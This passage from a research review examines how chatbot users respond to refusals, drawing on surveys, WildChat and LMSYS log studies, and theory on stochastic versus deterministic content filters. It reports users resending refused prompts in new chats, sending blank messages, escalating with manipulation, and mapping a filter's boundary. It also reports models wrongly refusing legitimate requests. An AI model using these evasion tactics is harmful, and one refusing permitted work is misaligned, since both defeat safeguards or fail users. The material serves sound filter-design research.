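SABER also tends to underestimate the risk. In the worst setting, it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 settings. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures mainly to an unusually high number of requests that passed almost always or almost never. Both models are well behind today's best, and all the requests came from one benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues, who fit the same kind of distribution, could check forecasts for only up to 10,000 attempts, and they note that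 AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more.

Risk also grew at different rates across the settings. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Ranking filters or attacks by their single-attempt results can therefore give the wrong order when a user keeps trying.

A Beta distribution implies that every request gets through eventually. To allow for requests that never do, Feng and colleagues assume that a share π of requests has a p of exactly zero. The share that gets through then levels off at 1 − π, as in the third spread above, where π is 0.9. Repeated attempts alone can't establish that a request's p is zero. If 100 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the filter is a fixed rule, such as a blocked-words list, an engineer can read the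 rule and show that resending the same request will never work.

### Habit and deterrence

Besides a user's weighing of the odds, psychology and criminology suggest two other reasons why an erratic filter might encourage repeated attempts. Both are hypotheses when applied to chatbots, and nobody appears to have tested them there.

Lloyd Humphreys reported in 1939 that habits rewarded only some of the time are slow to fade, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. In the usual experiment, as described in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, subjects learn that a response brings a reward, either every time or only sometimes, and then the rewards stop or shrink. Those rewarded only sometimes keep responding for longer. Most of the tests have used animals, according to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*.

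One explanation, similar to the reasoning about refusals above, is that occasional reward makes it harder to tell when rewards have stopped, according to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. If a resend has always worked, one failure is a clear sign of change. But if resends have worked one time in five, ten failures in a row will happen 11% of the time even when nothing has changed. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) names two rival explanations that rely less on calculation. In frustration theory, subjects learn to respond while they anticipate frustration, so the feeling no longer stops them. In sequential theory, they learn that a run of failures tends to end in a reward.

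If the effect carries over, people whose resends have sometimes worked may keep resending long after a provider makes its filter deterministic. The laboratory comparison doesn't match the chatbot case exactly, because it is between occasional and constant reward, whereas a deterministic filter never rewards a resend. People who have only used such a filter won't have formed the habit, so the effect would matter mainly for those who formed it with an older version or another chatbot. Rewording a prompt would still work sometimes, which could maintain a more general habit of persistence. Researchers could separate habit from belief by telling some users that the filter always repeats its decision. If those users stopped resending at once, they had been doing it because they believed the decision might change.

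Criminologists have argued that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Cesare Beccaria wrote in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer prison sentences do. By analogy, a filter that always refused a harmful request would discourage people more than one that usually refused it and occasionally led to a suspended account.

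The decision rule doesn't by itself predict that the certainty of a sanction matters more than its severity. If each attempt carries a chance s of a sanction of severity S, an attempt is worthwhile when pV > c + sS, so doubling s has the same effect as doubling S. The claim that certainty matters more is about how people respond to risk, and it needs evidence from people. A refusal is also a weak punishment, because it only withholds the answer and takes a few seconds of the user's time. The research on crime therefore applies better to account suspensions than to refusals.

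Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to the necessary evidence. The study uses run-to-run inconsistency as a natural experiment, comparing what users did after a refusal with what others did after the same model answered a nearly identical prompt. The outcome was whether the user sent another message, so the study tests neither hypothesis. Testing the habit hypothesis would require following individuals over time to see whether those whose earlier retries had worked persisted longer after a new refusal. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), studies of the effects of refusals have given little attention even to how often people encounter them.

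## What do people do after being refused?

In summer 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults about their chatbot use for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users gave usable answers to a longer survey. Of the 834 who answered a question about refusals, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them a task, 22% said one had done so once, and 20% said several times.

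Grosse and Ebert then asked the people who reported a refusal whether they had ever tried to get the refused content anyway. Of those who answered, 107 had not, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. The 231 who had tried were about a quarter of the regular users and about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal.

The survey counts all of these attempts as *jailbreaking*, a word that usually means deliberately trying to defeat a model's safety training. Grosse and Ebert use it for any attempt to overcome a chatbot's built-in limits, though they doubt that it fits such ordinary behaviour. Respondents were about equally likely to say they did it for fun, out of curiosity about the limits or to get the information. One wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

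These figures count people rather than refusals, so someone who accepted nine refusals and challenged the tenth is included among those who tried. The answers also depend on memory, and the questions didn't separate resending a prompt from rewording it, though chat logs can show the difference.

### Resends in the logs

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studies how people revised 275,635 prompts that asked for a story. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. Classifiers labelled 43.5% of the prompts explicit, for sexual, fetish or body-humour content. The models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others.

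WildChat stores each conversation separately, so a person who gets a refusal and opens a new chat appears to have left. To find these people again, Deshmukh and colleagues compared the opening 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of every prompt, cut into overlapping runs of three. Their measure of closeness was

similarity = runs that both prompts contain ÷ runs that at least one of them contains

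Two prompts counted as a match if they scored at least 0.5. For example, prompts with 100 and 110 different runs, 70 of them shared, score 70 ÷ 140, or 0.5. The researchers grouped all prompts connected by a chain of matches, then linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one in its group. This produced 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from one original prompt. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the grouping every time.

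Deshmukh and colleagues treated different internet addresses within a group of prompts as one user, because people switch networks or hide their location. This could occasionally merge strangers who had copied the same prompt from a forum. But without this kind of linking, revisions would be very hard to detect, since 94.2% of the linked prompts followed an earlier version in a different conversation.

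Of the sensitive prompts that users sent after a refusal, 17% repeated the refused prompt within two hours, with the text essentially unchanged. For the same users, the figure after other responses was 8%. Nearly half of the repeats after refusals might therefore have happened anyway, since people also resend prompts to get a different version of a story. The 17% is a share of prompts sent after a refusal, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

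For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal succeeded. Some users sent refused prompts again both in the same conversation and in new ones. Their resends succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the original one. If attempts were independent, such a user would need about four tries on average in new conversations and 14 in the original one.

The gap probably exists because the refusal stays in the conversation and the model reads it. Jordan's tests of newer models found that a refusal earlier in a conversation often makes further refusals more likely. Resending a prompt in the same conversation also changes the input, which now includes the refusal, so even a deterministic filter could change its decision. In a new conversation, the model starts again from the same text. The 28% is therefore the better measure of how much run-to-run inconsistency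 helps a persistent user, though some of these users may also have switched models.

### Persistence without a refusal

Most users who tried jailbreaks in the same logs seem to have arrived with one ready rather than turned to one after a refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83.1% of the trees containing jailbreak text, the text first appeared in the prompt that started the tree. Half of the trees have three prompts or fewer, but a prompt picked at random from a tree of three would come first only a third of the time.

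The true share may be lower than 83.1%. A rewording that changes most of the text falls below the 0.5 threshold and starts a new tree, so any earlier refusal is missed. People may also start with a jailbreak because they were refused weeks earlier or read about other people's refusals.

Long runs of revision are also common where the model never refuses. Deshmukh and colleagues found that users' explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as their other trees, and still 1.54 times as large when only trees without a refusal were compared. Most of the extra revising on explicit subjects therefore reflects interest in the subject. A simple count of prompts may not distinguish someone who has edited a prompt 50 times to get the story right from someone trying to get past a filter.

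### A natural experiment on refusals

Kireyev instead asked how many people stop after a refusal. The data came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a research website where visitors could try many models. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and cover 15 models. Kireyev analysed each model separately in each dataset, and 13 of the 19 model-dataset combinations had enough data for a precise estimate.

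The analysis used only conversations whose first message had at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. A language model judged whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message in the same conversation.

People who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused users with the rest would be misleading. For Koala 13B, an open model from 2023, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points.

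Because a model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in another, it is possible to compare more fairly what users do after a refusal and after an answer. One request, for the synopsis of an invented episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once. If only chance decided which conversations got a refusal, the difference in what users did next can be attributed to the refusal.

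Exact duplicates are too rare to carry the whole analysis. One of Kireyev's methods pairs refused prompts with near-identical answered ones. The main method uses every conversation and relies on two predictions made from the prompt's text and risk score. The first, m, is the chance that the user would have continued if the model had answered. The second, e, is the chance of a refusal. With Y equal to 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise,

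effect = [sum of (Y − m) over refused conversations − sum of e/(1 − e) × (Y − m) over answered ones] ÷ number of refused conversations

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they were predicted to do if answered. The second corrects for the prediction's errors on answered users, giving most weight to prompts the model was likely to refuse. In one refused *Encanto* conversation, m was 0.293 and the user left, which adds −0.293 to the total. In the answered one, m was 0.371, e was 0.497, and the user also left, which adds about +0.37. This pair alone is no evidence that the refusal drove anyone away. The estimate for that model averages over 36,410 conversations.

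The method assumes that, after accounting for the text and the risk score, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step. This assumption could fail if models react to a writing style that is typical of determined users and that the text measure misses. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

The method also needs a filter that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, because it compares the refused copies with the answered ones. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of its risky prompts, but its refusals were too predictable for a precise estimate.

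The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of users who sent another message. Kireyev took two samples from WildChat, one of general traffic and one of only prompts with some risk score.

| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
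| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala 13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
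| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, a refusal made users less likely to continue. For GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of refused users sent another message, and that about 27% would have if they had received an answer. The other six rows show no clear effect. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini is narrow enough to rule out an effect of one percentage point in either direction, while the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that refusals could have made users either less or more likely to continue.

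The effect for GPT-4o is larger on general traffic than on risky prompts. Since the model is the same in both cases, part of the effect must depend on who is asking and what they are asking for.

### Leaving the conversation or giving up

Kireyev counts users who open a new chat as having left, even if they retry the request there. Nearly all the revisions that Deshmukh and colleagues found in WildChat were in new chats, where resends also worked better.

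The matched pairs suggest that many people were trying again. In the three largest WildChat samples, both prompts came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of pairs, so one person probably sent both in most cases. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question twice within a month, dropping the conversation in which it refused and continuing the one in which it answered. In Kireyev's data, the conversation with the refusal counts as a user disengaging. The 13-point drop in continued conversations may therefore include both people who gave up and people who immediately started a new conversation.

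Kireyev also examined what people wrote when they stayed. Users sent another message in 3,046 (about 14%) of the 22,242 conversations in the 13 combinations that began with a refusal. A language model sorted the 2,651 messages that contained any text. It classed 58.3% as repeating or rephrasing the request and 19.5% as escalation, such as manipulation or threats. Another 9.8% changed the subject and 8.1% complained.

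Those percentages are shares of follow-ups, not of all refused users. Repeats, rephrasings and escalations together come to about 2,060 messages, or 9% of the conversations that began with a refusal. People also repeated or refined their request in 82.8% of follow-ups to answered prompts, so the 58.3% doesn't show that refusals make people repeat themselves. Escalation and complaints are better evidence of the effect of refusals. After an answer, escalation made up 6.5% of follow-ups, a third of its share after a refusal, and complaints made up 1.0%. Even this comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people who stay after a refusal are probably more determined than those who stay after an answer.

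Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo were unusually persistent. Of their messages after a refusal, 41% were blank, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. Sending a blank message takes even less effort than resending the prompt, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the estimated effect for this model fell to +1.9 points, so the apparent rise in engagement came mostly from individuals who kept trying.

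### How elaborate the attempts are

If getting past a filter took elaborate prompts, the effort would put most people off. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of such effort in six datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and records of two contests at the hacker conference DEF CON. From the total of 2.2 million conversations, they sampled 103,981 and measured the users' messages in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading.

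The comparisons between groups use Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Across 36 comparisons, the average was 0.016. The largest difference between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations was in length, at 0.20, so a random jailbreak message would be longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time.

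The result is weaker evidence about retries than the size of the data suggests, because Creo and colleagues defined a jailbreak by an automated toxicity score. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempted jailbreak but leaves out polite requests for something dangerous. It also doesn't consider whether a refusal came first.

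In WildChat, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way. If people had learned from refusals to write increasingly elaborate prompts, the average complexity should have risen. Individuals could still have learned this, since a steady arrival of new users would hide the change in the average.

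### People with harmless requests

Many people who are refused have done nothing wrong. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, and 13 of them had been refused while doing so. Such people have an obvious reason to reword their requests. People in general dislike refusals. In nearly 50,000 side-by-side comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, while normal answers won 36%.

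Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested how much an honest user gains by trying again. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a legitimate purpose. In one, a student on a marketing course asks how to imitate a celebrity's social media account. For each request they wrote a checklist, averaging 18 items, of the harmless information the user needed. They ran 5,970 multi-turn conversations with each of 14 models and counted how many items the replies covered.

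The first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user explained the purpose, total coverage across the conversation rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. When the user followed up without ever explaining it, total coverage reached only 15.3% to 49.6%, so the additional chances to cover items in a longer conversation can't account for the whole rise.

When users explained their purpose, the model's replies covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply. When they argued with the refusal or reworded the request without adding anything, the replies covered 7.1 points less than average. Someone who reacts to a mistaken refusal with annoyance will therefore tend to get a less complete reply than someone who calmly explains.

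When a user explains a request, the model has new information, so changing its decision isn't inconsistent. But the model can't check whether the explanation is true, and the extra help came with more harmful replies. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B.

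Another language model played the user in all these conversations. Human raters found most of its messages natural, but the benchmark can only show that trying again works for innocent people, not that they do it. Evidence that they do comes from the UK survey, in which some respondents kept going because they wanted information or thought the chatbot had misunderstood them.

### Whether inconsistency is the cause

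None of these studies varied how consistent a filter was and then observed what users did, and no other study appears to have done so. The closest experiment is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, in which 599 people saw an AI refuse none, two or four of 18 questions. It varied how often the AI refused, not whether it would refuse the same question twice. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, so participants couldn't ask again. Some refusals gave no reason and the others cited insufficient or conflicting information, but none mentioned safety. The experiment measured satisfaction, and participants rated unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, whether they saw two or four.

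The evidence that inconsistency encourages retries is therefore indirect. The logs show that people resend more often after a refusal and that resending helped, but not that people resend because it helps. For example, users succeeded more often in new conversations, but they opened new conversations for almost all their revisions, including those unrelated to a refusal.

The story logs can be used to estimate roughly how much a deterministic filter could change. If 17% of the prompts after a refusal were resends and 36% of those succeeded, about 6% of the prompts after a refusal got through just by being resent. A deterministic filter would stop nearly all of these, at least in new conversations. Most of the other 83% were edited versions of the refused prompt, which the filter would judge as new prompts.

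All three log studies draw on WildChat, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate sources. WildChat's users may also be unusual. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that they are more technically skilled than most people and that some came for the anonymity. They also reached OpenAI's models through someone else's account, so they had less reason to fear losing their own.

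The models are also old. The story study covers models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and the newest model in Kireyev's data, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025. Resending may work less often now. In Jordan's retries on newer models, no model gave mixed answers to more than 15% of refused prompts, but that test left out the plainly harmful prompts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 36% in the story logs.

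A provider could test the claim directly by randomly assigning users to one of two filters with the same overall refusal rate. One filter would always make the same decision on the same request, and the other wouldn't. The provider would then count how often each group resends or rewords requests across conversations. Kireyev notes that experiments on refusals usually mean answering some risky requests on purpose. This experiment could avoid that by varying decisions only on harmless requests that the filter tends to block by mistake.

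## Is a random filter harder to get past than a fixed one?

A deterministic filter blocks a refused request every time it is resent, but it may be easier to study. An attacker can send variations of the request and note which ones pass, knowing that those results won't change. A random filter takes longer to study because its answers are less reliable, but each attempt might get through. Computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to favour each side, mostly in work on image classifiers.

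### What a searcher can learn from refusals

Every deterministic filter has a boundary between the texts it blocks and those it allows, and a single try shows which side a text is on. Potash used this to search for the Wikipedia paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's filter. If one paragraph in a set of 1,024 is responsible and every answer is reliable, ten rounds of halving are enough to find it. Moonshot's answers weren't reliable, so Potash needed three passes in a row, instead of one, to clear a set. A filter that also returns a score reveals more, because the score shows how close a blocked text came to passing.

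The idea of using randomness against such searches predates today's chatbots. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who guesses which features of an email a spam detector relies on, then changes or removes them. Yang added randomness both when training a model and when using it. This made a random forest, which combines many decision trees, harder to evade on spam-filtering and intrusion-detection data.

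To see how much randomness slows a searcher, suppose that one wording of a request passes 10% of the time and another passes 20% of the time. The searcher wants to know which is better, with the usual statistical standards: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The standard formula gives

tries of each wording ≈ [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 200

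That makes 400 tries in total, where a deterministic filter would need two.

But about 20 tries of the first wording and 40 of the second will pass along the way. Someone who wanted a single answer would have had it long before learning which wording was better. Making the filter stricter hardly changes this. Telling a 1% pass rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 tries of each wording, and about 23 tries of one and 46 of the other will pass. Randomness therefore protects a filter mainly against people who want to map its boundary, perhaps to find a wording that works reliably, and much less against someone who needs one answer and can keep asking.

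The same noise hampers people who test filters to fix them. Partly for this reason, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. With a deterministic classifier, a tester can check a grid of inputs one by one and trust each result. When Lucas and colleagues did this for a published image classifier, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of a standard automated attack found 63%. They concluded that the classifier's design had made its weak points harder to find without making them rarer.

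### The price of a random decision

Lucas and colleagues call the main weakness of a stochastic classifier the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. If the provider instead makes the random draws once and reuses them for every request, the classifier becomes deterministic. On average, it makes as many mistakes on a first attempt as the stochastic version, but resending a request no longer produces new mistakes.

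This would settle the question if the randomness had no other benefit. To test that, Lucas and colleagues took three image classifiers that add random noise to each picture as a defence and made them deterministic by using the same noise every time. They measured how many pictures each version still labelled correctly when an attacker could alter the pictures slightly. For two of the classifiers, the fixed and random versions did about equally well. One of these, randomized smoothing, labels many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label. Its two versions performed about the same once they used about five copies.

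The third, DiffPure, uses an image generator to remove the noise again, along with any changes the attacker made. It scored 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when alternating between two patterns. With three, it matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues take this to mean that most of the protection comes from the noise removal, which is deterministic. Still, the drop of 21 percentage points with a single pattern is large. Some of that difference may be real protection from randomness, and some may only reflect how poorly the attack program handles changing answers.

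### Two filters with different gaps

Suppose a provider has two deterministic filters, A and B. Each misses harmful requests worded in a certain way, but no wording gets past both. The provider picks one filter at random, with equal chances, each time a request is submitted. A request worded to get past A then has a 50% chance of passing on one try and a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of passing at least once in five tries.

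Choosing randomly between the two filters is still better on a single try than using either one alone, because anyone who knew that filter's gap would get through every time. It is like matching pennies, a game in which a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who notices. The random choice also prevents anyone from finding a wording that always works, so someone who wanted 100 answers would need about 200 tries instead of 100.

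The provider could also run both filters and block a request if either one flags it. This rule is deterministic and closes both gaps, but it combines the filters' false alarms. If each filter blocks 2% of harmless requests, with no overlap, together they block 4%. Blocking only when both filters flag a request would cause no false alarms in this example but would leave both gaps open.

The table compares these rules on 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It assumes that people sending harmful requests choose the wording most likely to get past the rule in use. The first three columns of numbers are for a single try.

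| Rule | Harmful requests passed | Harmless requests blocked | Total errors | Harmful requests passed within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 100 | 18 | 118 | 100 |
| A or B at random | 50 | 18 | 68 | 97 |
| Block if either flags | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Block only if both flag | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing between the two filters at random makes fewer errors than using filter A alone, and blocking whatever either filter flags makes fewer still. Much of the theoretical dispute is about when this pattern holds in general.

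### For and against mixing

The best-known argument for randomness comes from *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). It describes a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses a small change to each input. If both play deterministically, the game has no stable outcome, because whenever the attacker uses the best attack against a classifier, the defender can do better by switching to another classifier.

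Their second theorem uses this to build a mixture of two classifiers. The first is any deterministic classifier, and the second is the best response to the best attack on the first. Using the first most of the time and the second occasionally, at random, gives a strictly lower worst-case risk than using the first alone. In a toy example, the attacker can succeed on eight points. Mixing in a second classifier makes six of those attacks work only half the time but creates three new ones that also work half the time, so the average number of successes falls to 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. Adversarial training, the standard method of training a classifier on attacked examples, only reduces it to 7.

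The theorem assumes that there are only two classes, that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, and that the attacker doesn't randomise. It guarantees an improvement but doesn't specify its size. To measure the benefit in practice, Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Under attack, the mixture labelled 55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier with adversarial training.

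That advantage depended on the attack used in the test, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed was poorly suited to mixtures. The attack in effect targeted a blend of the two classifiers, and a change that works well against the blend may fool neither of them. Under an attack that considers each classifier in the mixture in turn, the mixture did worse than the single classifier. This doesn't refute the theorem, but the original experiment no longer supports it.

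Dbouk and Shanbhag then worked out exactly when choosing between two classifiers at random helps. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), they call the risks of the two classifiers under attack η₁ and η₂. Let M be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps only if M is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. In that case, the best mixture is always 50/50, and

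risk of the mixture = (η₁ + η₂ − M) ÷ 2

If an attacker can beat each classifier on 40% of inputs and M is 20%, the mixture's risk is 30%. For the harmful requests in the two-filter example, η₁, η₂ and M are all 100%, which gives the 50% in the table. Mixing can't bring the risk below half that of the weaker classifier. M tends to be small in practice, because changes that fool one model often fool another. The result doesn't depend on how the classifiers work or on the inputs being images, so the same reasoning could apply to a list of possible rewordings.

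### Why two-class problems don't need randomness

A filter that only blocks or allows is a two-class classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that for any randomized two-class classifier, there is a deterministic one with equal or lower risk under attack.

The proof treats the stochastic filter as a random choice among deterministic ones. Let b(x) be the chance that the stochastic filter blocks text x. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic filter that blocks x whenever b(x) is greater than α. Picking α uniformly at random before each request blocks x with probability exactly b(x), just as the stochastic filter does.

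Mixing helps only when the members have different weak spots, and these filters share theirs. The rewording that gives the lowest b(x) is the best one against every threshold. The stochastic filter therefore gains nothing from the mixture, and its risk is the average of theirs:

risk of the stochastic filter = ∫ (risk of the filter with threshold α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

This holds if b is continuous or takes only finitely many values. Otherwise, the stochastic filter's risk is at least as high as the average. The deterministic filters can't all be worse than their average, so at least one does as well as the stochastic filter.

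In the two-filter example, b(x) is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many filters flag the text. A threshold below 0.5 means blocking if either flags, and a higher one means blocking only if both do. The first rule makes 36 errors and the second makes 100, for an average of 68, the same as the random choice.

The example also shows one limit of the theorem. The better deterministic filter may lie outside the original family. "Block if either flags" is neither A nor B, and a provider that uses it has to run both filters on every request. Choosing between A and B at random requires running only one, which saves a lot of computation when each filter is a large model.

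Second, the theorem is about total errors, so a deterministic filter that makes fewer errors overall can still make more of one kind. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 requests are harmful. The random choice makes about 25 errors, blocking if either flags makes 40, and blocking only if both flag makes 10. The last rule makes the fewest errors, but it lets through every reworded harmful request. If a missed harmful request counts as much as ten false alarms, the totals become 70, 40 and 100, and blocking if either flags is best again. The theorem holds with either weighting, but a provider has to decide how bad each kind of error is to know which deterministic filter to use.

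The result is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The settings differ, since theirs penalizes the attacker for changing inputs. Even in the same setting, both could be true if there were always room for further improvement. Every deterministic classifier could then have a mixture that beats it, and every mixture a deterministic classifier that does equally well.

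### When there are more than two classes

The theorem fails with three or more classes. Suppose pictures of cats, dogs and foxes are equally common, and an attacker can alter pictures of any two of these animals until they look the same, though no picture could pass for all three. A deterministic classifier can protect cats by labeling every ambiguous picture that could be a cat as a cat, but the attacker can then disguise every dog and every fox. No deterministic rule protects more than one animal, so the risk is at least two-thirds. A classifier that flips a coin between the two possible animals is wrong half the time, so the risk falls to one-half.

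Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues used graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025). They considered data made up of separate, countable inputs and identified three structural conditions the data must meet for randomness to help. They also constructed datasets for which switching from the best deterministic classifier to a random one significantly reduces the risk.

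This might matter for content filters with a third outcome, such as Anthropic's, which can add instructions that steer the model's answer instead of blocking it. But in the animal example, the attacker can gain from disguising every class. With content filters, people disguise harmful requests as harmless ones and have little reason to do the reverse, so the conflicts that make randomness useful seem less likely to arise.

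All of these theorems apply to a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues stated this limit in 2023 and explicitly set aside the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied. A filter that is best on one try can be a poor choice when users can resend, as the 50% and 97% figures in the two-filter example show. The experiments also come largely from image classification, where researchers can define the allowed changes precisely, for example by limiting how much each pixel may change. Nobody has an equally precise definition of which rewordings keep a request's aim.

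### Fixing the draws in advance

A provider can keep much of the benefit of a stochastic filter without letting users get a new random draw by resubmitting a prompt. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) describe a general method for two-class problems. Before deploying the filter, its developers make and store t random draws. For each request, the filter computes the decision under every stored draw and returns the majority decision. The result is deterministic because the filter uses the same draws every time.

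The number of draws has to be large enough that no rewording happens to win a majority of them. Suppose that even the best rewording of a request gets past the stochastic filter with probability at most 1/2 − η, where η is a safety margin. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one such rewording passes under most of the t draws is at most e^(−2tη²). If there are K possible rewordings, the chance that any of them does is at most K times as large:

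chance that some rewording wins the vote ≤ K × e^(−2tη²)

Because the last factor shrinks exponentially, t only has to grow with the logarithm of K. The theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues sets

t = (100/η²) × ln(K/δ)

where δ is a small chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can then beat the deterministic filter on at most a share δ of requests, plus those whose best rewording already got past the stochastic filter with probability 1/2 − η or more.

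For a million rewordings, a margin of 0.25 and a δ of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality applied directly shows that about 185 draws are enough. The formula gives about 29,500 for the same guarantee, which would take an absurd amount of compute, because its factor of 100 is larger than necessary. If 5% of harmful requests have a rewording that passes at least a quarter of the time, an attacker could beat the resulting filter on at most 6% of harmful requests. The guarantee covers all the rewordings at once, so the provider doesn't need to keep the draws secret.

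In an experiment on CIFAR-10, far fewer draws were enough. Ahmadi and colleagues took an image classifier that uses random weights in its first layer, trained 11 versions, each with its own fixed weights, and had them vote. Under three kinds of attack, the vote was right 63.0%, 66.0% and 67.0% of the time, compared with 62.5%, 64.5% and 65.9% for a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original classifier. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed version because training adapted each of the 11 to its own weights, a step the theorem doesn't require.

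A majority vote pushes pass probabilities toward 0% or 100%. A request that passed 2% of the time will almost certainly never pass, so there is no longer a reason to resend it, while one that passed 80% of the time will almost certainly always pass. When the probability is exactly 50%, as in the two-filter example, the margin is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The vote would go to whichever filter came up more often in the stored draws, and requests that filter misses would always pass. In that case, it is better to block a request if either filter flags it, because this uses what both filters detect.

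### Randomness that depends on the text

Another way to stop resends from working is to base the random draw on the request's text. The provider hashes each request with a secret key, so that outsiders can't predict the result, and uses the hash as the random seed. An identical request then always gets the same decision, which makes the filter deterministic.

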